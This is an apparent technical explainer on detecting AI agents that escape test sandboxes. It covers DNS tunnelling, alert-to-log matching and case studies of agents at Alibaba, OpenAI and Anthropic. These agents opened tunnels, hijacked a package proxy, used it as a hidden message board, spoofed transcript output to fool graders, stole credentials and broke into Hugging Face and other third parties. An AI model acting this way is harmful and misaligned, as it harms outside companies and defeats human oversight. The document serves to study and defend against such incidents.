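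Palo Alto Networks' *Uncommon network tunnel creation* is a broader alert that flags any tunnel unusual for the network. Its 30-day training period suits an office but not a test machine that exists for three hours, so testers would have to learn the normal pattern from many runs together. It also treats repeated alerts within 12 hours as duplicates, which could hide similar tunnels opened by several runs unless the system keeps runs separate. Palo Alto Networks rates the alert as informational, presumably because many odd tunnels in an office are harmless. The company advises checking the outside address against threat records, then finding the process and user that opened the tunnel, and both steps also work well for agent tests.

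Developers use these services to show colleagues an unfinished website or to work on a remote computer. ReliaQuest's *Protocol Tunneling* warns that attackers can blend in with this activity, and recommends blocking the domains that tools like ngrok use. The block should rarely interfere with testing, because few test tasks need a public web address. An allowlist already blocks these domains. Blocking Cloudflare's tunnels takes more care because Cloudflare also delivers many ordinary websites, so testers have to check the domain name as well as the IP address.

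### Detecting data in DNS queries

A machine can also send data out through DNS. A program on the machine breaks the data into pieces, writes each piece as letters and digits, and looks up the address of a name that begins with that text. If the name ends in example.com, the query eventually reaches the server responsible for example.com. Whoever controls that server collects the pieces and can send data back in the answers. The machine never connects to that server directly, because other DNS servers pass the query along.

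Unit 42, Palo Alto Networks' research group, explains that attackers favour DNS because most organisations leave it fairly open. A closed test network can have the same gap if its DNS server still resolves external domain names.

Long query names are one sign of a DNS tunnel, which tends to use much of the 253 characters allowed in a full DNS name because short names carry little data. *Protocol Tunneling*, a set of exercises for testing defences, includes one that checks whether over-long query names trigger an alert at a chosen threshold.

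The number of queries is harder to attribute to ordinary activity. If each name holds 200 characters of data in a 32-character alphabet, at 5 bits per character, a query carries 125 bytes. Sending a 48-megabyte archive would take 384,000 queries, or about 107 a second for an hour. Judging by the connection counts that Li and colleagues recorded, an ordinary run probably needs a few hundred lookups at most. Nearly all of the tunnel's names would also be different, because each one holds a new piece of data, so counting the distinct names under each domain is a good test.

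Randomness takes a little more work to measure. A common choice is Shannon entropy:

H = −Σ p log₂ p

Here p is the share of the text made up by one character, and the sum runs over all the different characters. Higher values mean a more even mixture. The letters of ordinary English text score about 4.2 bits per character, while 200 random characters from the 32-character alphabet score about 4.9. The measure works poorly on short names. The word "packages" scores 2.75, and a random eight-character name scores almost the same because no text of that length can score above 3. Testers get more reliable results by combining all the names under one domain before calculating the score.

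Legitimate services can produce similar queries. Unit 42 lists load balancing and security monitoring among the less familiar uses of DNS. Some content networks give their machines long, random-looking names, and some security programs put a suspicious file's fingerprint in a query to check whether the file has been seen before. Hacking tests can also cause false alarms, because an agent may try thousands of likely names under one domain to find a target's servers. These names are mostly short and readable, and most of the lookups return an error because the name doesn't exist.

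A program can also send its DNS lookups inside encrypted web traffic, a method called DNS over HTTPS, so they do not appear in the ordinary DNS log. MITRE suggests keeping a list of the servers that should handle such lookups and flagging any others. Web browsers use DNS over HTTPS too, so testers who allow a browser should check its settings before treating this traffic as suspicious.

### Matching alerts to agent records

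These signs don't show who opened the tunnel. The ROME team had to match the firewall's alerts to its training records before it could stop looking for an intruder, and a match on time alone would have been weak evidence. Suppose an agent spends 20% of its time running code. An unrelated alert has a 20% chance of occurring while the agent is running code, but the chance that five unrelated alerts all do is only about 0.03%. If 50 such agents are running at once, almost any alert will occur while at least one of them is running code.

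Testers therefore need to match each alert to a machine as well as a time. They can trace the alert's source address to a sandbox if they know which sandbox had that address at that moment, since a later run may reuse it. If many sandboxes share one outside address, testers also need the log of the device that translates between inside and outside addresses. The clocks on all these systems have to agree for the records to be matched correctly.

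The alert time can still be misleading, because a firewall may take minutes to recognise a pattern. All the records in this invented example come from the same test machine.

| Time | Record | Entry |
|---|---|---|
| 02:09:10 | Transcript | The agent asks the shell to install a Python library |
| 02:09:14 | Process log | The library's installer starts an SSH program with the option -R |
| 02:09:15 | Flow log | A connection to 198.51.100.7, port 22, begins |
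| 02:14:38 | Transcript | The agent runs the project's tests |
| 02:14:40 | Firewall | Alert: possible tunnel to 198.51.100.7 |

The flow log records when the connection began, which lets an investigator trace it to the installation. The process log then shows that the installer started the tunnel. An investigator who instead searched the transcript around the time of the alert would wrongly blame the project's tests. The agent made the tool call, but it may not have detected that the library contained anything malicious.

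Some readers suspect that something like this happened at Alibaba. A commenter on *sfv's Shortform*, a thread on the discussion site LessWrong, suggested that the agent might have installed a malicious package, arguing that a reverse tunnel is almost useless to an agent already inside the network but very useful to an outside attacker. Reverse tunnels are certainly useful to attackers. MITRE ATT&CK's *Application Layer Protocol* lists a group called Velvet Ant that used reverse SSH tunnels to communicate with victims' machines. But the commenter's claim about agents is too strong, because GPT-5.6 Sol used a tunnel to expose a server in its test environment.

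The team wrote that the agent was "proactively initiating" the relevant tool calls, which suggests that they saw more than the accidental installation of a bad package. Their reading deserves some weight because they had the logs. But they published no extract from the logs, and a tool call that installs a bad package also leads to network activity. The command that opened the tunnel and the name of the program that launched it would probably show whether the agent or a package was responsible.

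The agent may not have been ROME. The paper describes the incident in its section on preparing training data, and elsewhere it describes how stronger "teacher" models, including Claude and a large Qwen model, produced examples for ROME. A commenter on *The first confirmed instance of an LLM going rogue*, a LessWrong post about the paper, argued that one of these teachers might have been responsible. The paper also places the behaviour in reinforcement learning, which suggests the agent was ROME, but it doesn't reconcile the two accounts.

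Another commenter on that post quoted a statement from the social network X as Alibaba's follow-up. According to the statement, a model was given the task of investigating unusual processor use on a server, and simulated a cryptocurrency miner to create a suspicious process. Everything happened inside a "strictly isolated sandbox", with no effect on anything outside. That task would explain the mining, but the statement doesn't fit the paper's description of behaviour outside the intended sandbox and a tunnel to an external address. It may be wrong or may concern a different event. The team and Alibaba didn't respond to questions from Axios, or from the Australian newspaper The Age for its column *The curious case of the AI bot that went rogue* (2026).

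The paper also doesn't give the incident's dates, the number of alerts or affected episodes, or the owner of the outside address. Without the tunnel's start and end times, outsiders can't tell how long it went unnoticed. The team doesn't say what the task was, how much mining took place, or how a sandboxed agent got access to the GPUs. Its sandbox software included a proxy meant to enforce egress policies, but the paper doesn't explain how an SSH connection got out anyway.

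After the incident, the team built training scenarios with hidden security hazards, along with examples of agents completing tasks safely, and used the examples in later training. Axios and Live Science report that the team also tightened the restrictions on the model. The paper's account of the incident describes only the new training data and mentions no change to the firewall or the sandbox's network rules.

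## OpenAI's models and Hugging Face: an attack through a permitted proxy

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a hacking test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents had no direct internet access, but their sandboxes could reach a proxy that fetched software packages, which the agents turned into a general route to the internet. OpenAI's monitoring had raised two alerts about the agents' activity before the break-in. Staff investigated both, and OpenAI then resumed the tests.

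### The test and its proxy

The test was ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks in which an agent must exploit a software flaw to retrieve a flag. OpenAI explains in its August technical report that it ran the test without the filters that normally block dangerous hacking requests, because it wanted to measure the most its models could do. An internal research model trained to be highly persistent carried out most of the attack, and GPT-5.6 Sol did the rest.

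Agents sometimes need to install packages. OpenAI didn't want them contacting public package registries directly, so it gave them access to Artifactory, a JFrog program that OpenAI ran on its own servers. Artifactory fetched packages from the internet, kept copies and passed them to the agents. On July 21, OpenAI (2026) described this setup as a "highly isolated environment".

Some of the tasks were probably impossible. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of them, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents later discussed with one another. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that the agents mainly wanted to learn how to fool the automated scorer. They had worked out how to generate the flags, but believed the scorer would read their transcripts and reject any flag they hadn't obtained through the intended flaw. OpenAI's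 version of the test didn't check this, so the agents gained nothing by attacking Hugging Face.

### Warnings in May, June and early July

OpenAI later found that an agent first wrote a file to Artifactory on April 20. In May, during training, agents began using Artifactory as a message board to leave notes for one another, and on May 26 they got it to fetch material from arbitrary websites. An internal team noticed some of this around that time. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the leaders who handled the next security incident, in July, weren't aware of the message board or its significance.

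On June 26, agents gained administrator rights on Artifactory. The next day, a monitoring tool flagged a port sweep, in which a machine tries many ports to see which services answer. Responders traced it to ExploitGym and correctly concluded that agents were using Artifactory as a message board and as a route to other machines. This was two weeks before the break-in, but the on-call staff advised that the run didn't need to stop.

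The agents' heavy use of Artifactory made it fail late on July 4. After another alert on July 5, responders found that agents had taken control of it. OpenAI took it offline, revoked the agents' credentials, blocked the flaw they had used and limited the kinds of request they could make. Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI believed it had fixed the problem. Hacking tests resumed on July 7. Just after midnight UTC on July 8, agents reached a public bug-tracking site through the rebuilt Artifactory.

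### The spread to Hugging Face

Later on July 8, an agent started a new message board by writing messages into folder names on Artifactory. METR counted more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 1,200 agents that used the main board, out of tens of thousands that OpenAI had launched. About 700 of the 1,200 later took part in the attack.

On July 9, an agent that had taken control of the machine hosting its sandbox tried to connect to the internet directly. OpenAI's outbound controls blocked the connection, so the agent exploited a flaw in Artifactory to reach the internet. Agents guessed that Hugging Face might hold material about their tests. Between July 10 and 13, they used login tokens that Hugging Face users had accidentally made public and exploited flaws in how its servers processed uploaded datasets. They ran code on 41 of those servers, gained administrator-level access to a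 cluster of machines and downloaded four private code repositories.

According to the summary of Hugging Face's post-mortem, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), the only customer content the agents accessed was five datasets that appeared to be connected with the hacking tests. Schneier (2026) reproduces the summary in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*.

### Relaying traffic through other people's accounts

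OpenAI found that agents had used four accounts on four other outside services during the attack. All four accounts belonged to other people. The agents relayed traffic and staged files through one, stored data in another, and only read from the remaining two.

The relay appears to have been an application that a customer of the cloud computing company Modal had put online for CyberGym, a related hacking test. Modal's chief technology officer, quoted in Willison (2026), said the customer had left the application open for anyone on the internet to run code. The storage account appears to have been on a package-hosting platform that OpenAI calls Organization 1. Agents found the account's login in a public archive of leaked text.

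Agents used the relay to query other companies' services with exposed credentials, forward requests through short-lived tunnels and return results through public text-sharing sites. A relay like this splits the evidence between organisations. OpenAI's records could show traffic going from Artifactory to a reputable cloud company, and Hugging Face's could show traffic arriving from that cloud company, but only the relay had evidence of both.

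While stopping the intrusion, Hugging Face retrieved some of the agents' logs from the relay. It used them to reconstruct about 17,600 actions, which it matched to its own server logs. According to the daily counts in noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, more than a quarter of the actions took place on July 9 and 10. The agents hadn't got any data out of Hugging Face's servers by then, so the company's own logs probably contained little trace of those actions.

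The agents also hid traffic inside Hugging Face's own service. They posted commands in a public dataset on the site, and a program on the captured servers checked it every five seconds. Contact with that site would have looked normal for servers that process datasets. The regular timing is a better clue, since one server checking every five seconds makes 17,280 requests a day at nearly equal intervals.

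An alert for new account registrations would have missed most of this, because the agents relied on existing accounts. Some tried to create accounts on Hugging Face, but OpenAI told METR that it hadn't observed any succeed. Testers who use an inspecting proxy can look for logins with credentials they didn't issue, whether the account is new or old.

### What the records show, hour by hour

The times below are in UTC and come from OpenAI's technical report, except for the first and last actions in Hugging Face's reconstruction.

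| Time | Event | Who noticed at the time |
|---|---|---|
| May 26, 18:24 | Agents first use Artifactory to reach arbitrary outside sites | An OpenAI team saw disallowed internet access at about this time |
| June 26, 20:15 | Agents gain administrator rights on Artifactory | An alert on June 27 about a port sweep; the run continued |
| July 4, late | Artifactory fails under the load | An alert on July 5; OpenAI rebuilt Artifactory |
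| July 8, 00:06 | Agents reach an outside site through the rebuilt Artifactory | No alert reported |
| July 9, 02:28 | First action in Hugging Face's reconstruction | Found afterwards |
| July 9, 08:30 | Agents run code in the Modal customer's application | No alert reported |
| July 11, 04:38 | A Hugging Face server returns internal data | No time of detection published |
| July 11, 16:07 | Agents run their first command on a Hugging Face server | No time of detection published |
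| July 13, 14:14 | Last action in Hugging Face's reconstruction | Hugging Face had found the intrusion and cut off access that day |
| July 19, 12:03 | Agents misuse Artifactory's identity in OpenAI's cloud systems | OpenAI's monitoring tool raised an alert |
| July 19, 17:37 | OpenAI begins stopping ExploitGym runs | OpenAI's responders |

Hugging Face ended the agents' activity on its own systems on July 13, but agents kept attacking OpenAI's internal network for six more days. OpenAI had blocked new ExploitGym runs by July 20, and reported shutting down all work with that family of research models by July 23. It found one more version still running on July 29.

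### Who noticed first

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on July 16, credits the company's own anomaly-detection system with finding the break-in. A language model sorted through security telemetry, and several signals together exposed the intrusion. Hugging Face didn't yet know whose agents were responsible. The disclosure says the company detected the intrusion "earlier this week". That week began on Monday, July 13, so the detection probably came about two days after the first data left its servers. Mexico Business News' *OpenAI AI Breached Four More Online Services* puts the delay at about three days.

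In its July 21 announcement, OpenAI says that Hugging Face detected and stopped the activity on its own systems, and that OpenAI's security team "discovered this anomalous activity internally". The second statement comes right after an account of the attack on Hugging Face's servers, so a reader could easily conclude that OpenAI had spotted that attack independently.

According to the technical report, the alert on July 19 concerned OpenAI's own cloud systems, and nothing at the time connected it to Hugging Face. OpenAI had contacted Hugging Face two days earlier, but only as a customer asking whether its data was affected. On July 20, OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face credentials among the files that agents had stored with Organization 1, and contacted Hugging Face again. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials after the break-in. Willison (2026), in *Now we have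 a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, identifies the July 20 discovery as the moment OpenAI realised that the two incidents were one. Hugging Face had also found the same Organization 1 account and the network name of OpenAI's Artifactory server in its own investigation.

Hugging Face found the break-in itself and then reported it to law enforcement. Some commentary credits a call from the FBI with the discovery, but neither Hugging Face's disclosure nor OpenAI's technical report mentions one.

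Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI agent goes rogue and hacks popular AI community* relays a Reuters report that the attacker remained unidentified for about a week. OpenAI told Reuters that the report contained "several inaccuracies" but didn't name them, according to Gridinsoft's *OpenAI Agent Hacked Hugging Face*. OpenAI's timeline has since confirmed a similar delay of nine days between the first command on a Hugging Face server and the discovery that OpenAI's agents had sent it.

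Hugging Face itself was the first to notice the attack. OpenAI staff had noticed the agents' misuse of Artifactory weeks earlier but hadn't stopped it permanently.

### Why misuse of a permitted proxy is hard to spot

When an agent installs a package, its test machine connects to the proxy, which connects to a registry if it doesn't already have a copy of the package. When an agent misuses the proxy to reach some other website, the test machine makes the same first connection. Rules that flag new or rare destinations can't catch that connection, because the proxy is on every run's list of destinations. Testers have to look at how much data moves, what kind of request the agent sends and when, and where the proxy connects next.

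**Volume** can reveal large transfers if testers measure it for each run. On July 12, an agent used Artifactory to download a private 731 MB file. If 10,000 agents had each downloaded 50 MB of packages through the same proxy, that file would have added only 0.15% to the total, but the robust score would probably flag it in the figures for a single run. Messages are much smaller. METR counted 70,000, an average of 58 for each agent on the board. At 200 characters each, 58 messages would total about 12 KB, less than many packages.

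**Request type** is more promising, because few tasks require an agent to create files or folders on a package proxy. Testers should still check ordinary runs first, since some installation tools send a list of packages to the registry to look for known flaws.

**Timing** is a weaker signal. A steady stream of requests hours after the first installations is unusual, but an agent may also discover late in a run that it needs another tool.

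**The proxy's onward connections** are the best place to look. A package proxy needs to reach only a short list of registries, not a public bug tracker. Testers can enforce that list with a separate firewall, so an agent that takes over the proxy can't change it. Agents reached the bug tracker on July 8, so any limits on Artifactory's own connections either didn't cover that site or didn't work. A list of registries would still have gaps, because Organization 1 hosts packages for many users, and Artifactory fetched agents' files from an account there much as it might fetch an ordinary package.

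Testers also need to know which run caused each outside connection the proxy makes. At first, OpenAI's agents all shared one Artifactory login, so the login couldn't be used to tell them apart. OpenAI removed that login in early July, but the new message board used requests that needed no login. The proxy therefore has to record the test machine's address with every request and link it to the outside connection that follows.

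OpenAI published precise times and some response codes for these requests, so records of them existed. OpenAI usually doesn't say which log these details came from, and some may come from transcripts.

| Signal | What investigators later found | Alert at the time |
|---|---|---|
| Volume | Enough traffic to make Artifactory fail on July 4; a 731 MB download on July 12 | July 5, after the failure; none reported for the download |
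| Request type | Files written from April 20; folders used as messages from July 8 | None reported, though a team saw message-board activity in late May |
| Timing | Times of key requests, to the minute | None reported |
| Onward connections | Requests to arbitrary sites from May 26, and again from July 8 | None reported, though a team saw internet access in late May |
| Refused direct connection | An agent blocked on July 9 before it went through Artifactory | None reported |

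The refused connection was perhaps the best missed opportunity to catch the agents. An agent with no permission to use the internet had tried to connect to it directly, from a machine it should never have controlled. Such attempts should be rare enough for a person to investigate each one. This one happened about a day before agents found the login tokens they used against Hugging Face.

A baseline built from earlier runs might not have helped, because agents had been misusing Artifactory since the spring.

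### METR's investigation and the altered transcripts

Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI's offices studying the message board and about 1,300 transcripts. Their most important finding for detection is that agents had found a way to make a transcript show one command while the machine ran another. At least 96 transcripts, about 7%, contained clear signs of this.

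The examples METR found were small tests. In one, the transcript shows the output "SPOOFTEST" for a command that should have printed "REAL". The setup also left visible traces in the transcript. But METR warns that it could have missed more sophisticated cases, and says its automated search overlooked at least one agent that had altered its record.

OpenAI reports that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors see. This seems to conflict with METR's finding, because OpenAI supplied the transcripts that contained the false output. The two statements could both be true if the graders and monitors use a different record, but OpenAI doesn't say whether they do. Testers can guard against false output by comparing the commands in a transcript with a process log that they collect from outside the agent's machine. In this case, some agents had also taken over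 the machine hosting their sandbox, so testers would have needed to keep a copy of that machine's log elsewhere.

METR's published reservations are mostly about the evidence it had. Its agreement with OpenAI excluded OpenAI's safeguards, internal investigation and planned fixes, so METR didn't assess why the alerts had failed. OpenAI also set the review period, June 26 to July 13, which left out the activity in May and the alert on July 19. METR couldn't question the main model, and it relied heavily on AI agents, which it calls "often-unreliable", to read the transcripts. OpenAI could redact non-public information, and it allowed no more than thirty direct quotations from the agents' reasoning. METR says the redactions removed nothing important to its conclusions, except where its report notes otherwise.

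The researchers' first visit was meant to last two days. After complaints about missing data, OpenAI invited them back twice in August, gave them a much fuller set of transcripts and let them run more analysis at once. METR praised this cooperation. It also acknowledged that its worry about discouraging other companies from inviting outside investigators had affected some decisions about how to edit the report, though it stands by its findings. The Decoder reports that METR wants AI companies to log incidents of this kind systematically and investigate the most serious ones in depth.

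### The monitoring changes OpenAI announced

OpenAI removed Artifactory from the research environment where the agents had run. It is restricting outbound traffic to approved destinations, with separate controls on the sandbox and the wider cluster. It also announced checks for intrusions, data theft and unusual volumes on approved connections, which carried the July traffic. Other additions include sensors on host machines and decoys that raise an alert when an agent touches them.

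The largest change is to how OpenAI monitors agents' reasoning. It already had automated monitors that read what models write as they work through a task, but it hadn't run them on these tests. It now requires them for all training and testing in which a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools. According to OpenAI, the current system would have alerted its security team more than a day before agents breached Hugging Face.

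This is plausible, because the agents wrote openly about what they were doing. One noted that it was attacking an outside company with a leaked token, "potentially outside intended scope". But OpenAI says it used hindsight to improve the monitors in its investigation. If the current system includes those improvements, its success on this incident is weaker evidence of how it would handle a new one.

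An earlier alert would have helped only if someone had acted on it, and in June nobody stopped the run. OpenAI has therefore changed its rules for responding to alerts as well. It aims to notify staff within 30 minutes after a reasoning monitor flags something concerning. The most severe alerts page someone at any hour, and responders must pause the activity if they can't show within another 30 minutes that the alert was a false alarm. OpenAI is also building a way to stop tests automatically if nobody answers. Hugging Face made a similar change after an attack spread through its systems over a weekend, and says a serious alert will now page someone within minutes on any day.

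The events of July 19 suggest how much the time limit could matter. OpenAI took 5 hours and 34 minutes to stop the runs after the 12:03 alert. In that time, agents stole access tokens, read 956 stored secrets and took over a host machine. The secrets included credentials for the sensors of the monitoring tool that had raised the alert. If staff had treated the alert as severe and used the full hour that the new rules allow for notification and review, they would have paused the runs by 13:03, before the token theft began at 14:43.

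## Anthropic's and Irregular's tests: real companies reached and found in later review

OpenAI's announcement on July 21 prompted Anthropic to check whether Claude had reached the internet from a test that should have been sealed. Anthropic began reviewing transcripts and stopped all its cybersecurity tests on Thursday, July 23. By Friday it had found three incidents among 141,006 runs, and it found a fourth in August. Irregular had built the test environment in all four cases, and neither company noticed any of the incidents as they happened.

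### Four incidents and how long each went unnoticed

All four tests were capture-the-flag exercises on machines that had internet access, although the prompt said there was none. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) gives the fullest account of them.

Claude Opus 4.7 spent most of its run attacking the right target without finding the flag. It then looked for anything else belonging to the fictional company and came across a real company with a nearly identical name. This mistake happened in four runs. In the most aggressive one, the agent downloaded users' email addresses and chat histories and deleted an account.

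Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on the Python Package Index (PyPI) for the simulated target to install. Publishing required a PyPI account, which required an email address, and the agent spent much of the run looking for a provider that would give it one. Fifteen outside machines installed the package. One belonged to a security company and leaked credentials, which the agent used to get into that company's database. PyPI's security systems removed the package in less than an hour.

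The test environment shut down an internal research model's target machine after 24 hours. While looking for a replacement, the model broke into someone else's system on the same block of network addresses, and stopped when it recognised a real company's name.

In the fourth incident, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally cut off its own target by giving it an IP address that conflicted with another machine's. The agent tried to abandon the task, but a fault in Anthropic's harness stopped the command from working. The agent then took over a third party's machine and read one person's personal information.

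| Model | Date of the run | Found | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early Opus 4.6 | January 2026 | August 2026 | Six to eight months |
| Opus 4.7 (four runs) | Not published | July 24 | Up to about 16 weeks |
| Mythos 5 | Not published | July 24 | Up to about 16 weeks |
| Research model | Probably June 2026 | July 24 | Three to eight weeks |

The 16-week limit comes from Anthropic's statement that the earliest incidents it reported in July date to April. The June date is inferred from the research model's reasoning, which treats June 2026 as the current date.

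### How a fictional name led to a real company

Opus 4.7's test simulated a malicious employee trying to get into a company's database. According to Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents*, its engineers invented the company's name. They usually check that an invented name doesn't belong to a real company or website, but this time they missed a little-known domain. The agent's instructions included the company's name and the target's internal addresses. In a handful of runs, agents targeted the real domain anyway.

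Irregular hasn't published the DNS lookups, but a program that connects to a site by name must first find its address. Suppose the fictional company's chat server is at 10.0.6.20 on the simulated network, and a stranger owns the .com domain that matches the company's name.

1. The agent finds no flag on the chat server, so it tries the company's main website and asks the simulated network's DNS server for the address.
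2. That server has an entry for the chat server but none for the main website, so it passes the question to the public DNS system.
3. The public system returns the stranger's real address, 203.0.113.80.
4. The agent's machine connects to that address, and the real website answers because nothing blocks the connection.

Testers can prevent the second step by making their own DNS server responsible for the fictional company's whole domain, so that it returns a response that the main website doesn't exist. They can also choose a name ending in ".test" or ".example", which nobody can register on the public internet, although this makes the exercise less realistic. If they want an ordinary name, Irregular now recommends checking it again before each run because people register new domains all the time.

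These precautions would have helped with only one of Anthropic's four incidents, because in the other three the agents attacked outside parties whose names had nothing to do with the exercise. A closed network would have stopped all four. Irregular says the issue came from a single test scenario, but Anthropic says each of its incidents involved a different one.

### Flagging connections outside the range

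A simulated network has a known set of addresses, and Irregular had even put the target's addresses in the agent's instructions. The simplest detection rule is therefore to flag any connection to an address outside the simulated network. For example, if the network's addresses run from 10.0.4.0 to 10.0.7.255, the rule flags a connection to 203.0.113.80. It requires no baseline and no judgment about what the agent was trying to do.

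Anthropic numbered the agents' actions in its published timelines, which allows an estimate of how much warning the rule would have given. The times below assume that each agent worked at a steady pace, and are based on Anthropic's figure of roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work for the incident runs.

| Model | First known outside contact | Serious harm | Estimated warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7 | About action 1,816 | Downloads users' email addresses from action 1,841 | 7 to 25 minutes |
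| Mythos 5 | Action 30 | Publishes the package from about action 1,395 | 7 to 25 hours |
| Research model | By action 597 | Breaks into a neighbouring system after action 772 | 1 to 5 hours |

With Mythos 5, someone who read the alert the next morning might still have stopped the run in time. An alert for Opus 4.7 might have come after the download if it was based on AWS's default flow logs, because those can take 20 minutes to arrive. A firewall that refuses the connection and then raises the alert would have avoided this problem.

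The rule also has to cover every machine in the range. The research model reached the internet by routing its traffic through the target machines, and the early Opus 4.6 used the same path. In cases like these, the agent's machine may connect only to 10.0.6.20, which is in the range, and 10.0.6.20 then connects to the outside. A rule that covered only the agent's machine would not detect that outside connection.

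For targets hosted in a public cloud, testers should list individual addresses rather than whole blocks. If a target's address is 198.51.100.40, the other addresses between 198.51.100.0 and 198.51.100.255 may belong to strangers. The research model attacked neighbours of this kind, so a rule that listed the whole block would have missed the break-in. Testers should also remove each address when its machine shuts down, because the cloud provider may give the address to another customer.

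Monitoring the target can give an even earlier warning. The research model and the early Opus 4.6 both started looking elsewhere after their targets became unreachable. A program that checks every minute whether the target still responds could have paused both runs before any outside break-in. The early Opus 4.6 also tried to give up eight times, and any of those attempts could have triggered an alert. When Anthropic replayed the research model's run with a working command for ending the task, the model gave up every time within four turns of finding that its target was down.

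### Tests that need outside tools

The rule works best when a test needs nothing from the internet. Irregular argues that some tests need internet access, because real attackers use it and a test without it may understate what a model can do. In such a test, every software download would trigger the rule. AISI's agents could fetch tools from anywhere, so they would probably have triggered it in most runs.

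Testers can reduce the problem by installing common tools on the machines beforehand and keeping copies of software packages inside the range. For anything else, they can add a short list of permitted outside sites. The rule then flags any destination that is neither in the range nor on the list. Unlike the first-seen rule, this rule depends on what the testers permitted, regardless of what earlier runs did.

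If PyPI had been on the list so that agents could install packages, this version of the rule would not have fired when Mythos 5 published a package there. But the agent started contacting email providers at about action 85, more than 1,300 actions before it published anything. A hacking exercise rarely needs a real email provider, so the rule would still have fired early. It would work less well against an agent that needed only the permitted sites, or one that misused a package proxy as OpenAI's agents did. Detecting those agents requires the rules on uploads and on the proxy's onward connections.

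Anthropic has since adopted a strict policy for tests of unreleased models. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), test environments should by default be able to reach only the model's API, and testers should verify this before every test. If an outside firm says a test needs the internet, Anthropic will work with it to find out whether they can reliably detect and stop a run that leaves its scope.

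### Why existing monitoring missed the break-ins

Anthropic monitored some high-risk tests as they ran, but it generally used automated reviews of a sample of transcripts afterwards. It hasn't published the sample size. A random 5% sample of runs would have had about a 26% chance of including at least one of the six runs Anthropic reported in July.

Irregular apparently had monitoring too. Red Sky Alliance's *Are AI Tests, Safety Risks?* reproduces a TechCrunch article in which an unnamed source says monitoring was in place but wasn't sufficient on its own. Heather Ceylan, chief information security officer at the software company Box, told TechCrunch that in several of the summer's incidents "no one caught it when it happened". She was sure there had been signals the companies could have detected.

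Irregular's explanation is that hacking tests are full of real attack activity. Existing security tools flag most of it. The firm says the incidents occurred in fewer than 1 in 10,000 advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of turns. At that rate, a monitor that wrongly flagged 1% of harmless runs would produce at least 100 false alarms for each real incident.

Anthropic's later experiments support this explanation. The company took the filters that block dangerous hacking requests in its public models and ran them on the transcripts of the three incidents it had reported in July. The filters flagged more than 40% of the turns in each transcript, including many from before the agent had reached the internet. Had they been active, the filters would have stopped the test as well as the incidents.

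Irregular's explanation is convincing for monitors that judge the agent's behaviour, but it doesn't apply to the out-of-range rule, which distinguishes attacks on 10.0.6.20 and 203.0.113.80 by address even if the agent uses the same commands for both. If the network is supposed to be closed, a single successful connection to the outside proves that something is wrong, however many attacks the agent has made inside the range.

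The companies may not have agreed on whether the network was supposed to be closed. OpenAI and Anthropic both say the tests were meant to be isolated but a misconfiguration left them online, though Anthropic also refers to a misunderstanding with Irregular. *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (Sabin, 2026) cites a source who said that Irregular and the AI companies weren't fully aligned on how the "typically internet-enabled" tests should run. If Irregular's staff expected some outside traffic, they would have had little reason to set up the rule or act on its alerts. Testers and their contractors therefore need a written egress policy before the rule can be useful.

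Irregular hasn't said what its monitoring checked, so it isn't clear whether the monitoring included a rule on destinations. Anthropic now uses an automated monitor on its own tests. If the agent is trying to escape or has unexpectedly reached the internet, the monitor blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. In Anthropic's trials, monitors of this kind reliably caught the behaviour seen in the incidents, but Anthropic already understood those incidents, so a new kind of escape might be harder to catch.

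### Searching old transcripts

Anthropic's first review found three incidents within a day, so nearly all of the delay came before anyone searched. Because there were so many transcripts and Anthropic wanted to disclose quickly, it relied on an agentic search, in which an AI agent chooses what to look for and which records to open. This is fast, but the agent may never open some of the records.

The search missed a set of transcripts from runs that also had internet access. Anthropic noticed them in August while gathering material for METR, and found the January incident when it scanned them. It hasn't explained why the search missed them. The problem seems to have been incomplete coverage, since scanning these transcripts was enough to find the incident. Testers can guard against this by starting with a complete list of the runs in each environment and checking off each one. Such a list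 would have been especially useful here because the January run used the same route to the internet as the research model.

Anthropic's wider September search covered about 481 million transcripts, including many from training and from tests unrelated to hacking. The first-stage scan passed 9.2 million of them, about 1.9%, to Claude for the second stage.

The first-stage scan has to use little enough compute to run on every transcript, so it will select many harmless ones. A web address may appear in a software manual, or the agent may mention a site without connecting to it. To confirm a connection, reviewers need to find evidence of a reply from outside or a matching entry in the network logs. The scan can also miss a connection if a script builds the address as it runs and never prints it.

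The search found all four known incidents again, which is encouraging, but four is a small sample. A method that catches 70% of such incidents would find all four about 24% of the time. Testers could get a better estimate by hiding several dozen invented incidents among the transcripts and counting how many the search finds.

In the second stage, the agent's reasoning can mislead the reviewer. Anthropic ran part of its existing after-the-fact monitoring on the Mythos 5 transcript, and the monitor flagged only about 1% of the agent's actions. The agent had repeatedly written that everything was simulated, which misled the monitor. When Anthropic removed the reasoning and left the commands and their results, the monitor flagged about 50%.

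Mythos 5 judged the evidence better when it saw it out of context. Anthropic showed fresh copies of the model the result of each command separately, and the copies judged 79% of the results to be from real systems. In the original run, the model's reasoning had clearly identified about 1% of the evidence as real.

Removing the reasoning doesn't always help. The same monitor flagged nothing in the commands or results of the research model's break-in, and caught it only because the agent had noticed the harm and written about it. It is probably best to review each selected transcript twice, once with the reasoning and once without, and have a person read any that either review flags.

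Other organisations have searched their own records since the summer. METR (2026) reported on August 31 that an initial scan had found no evidence that agents hacked third parties during its tests. METR promised a more detailed update, which seems wise given what Anthropic's first search missed.

### Incidents at Meta and Google

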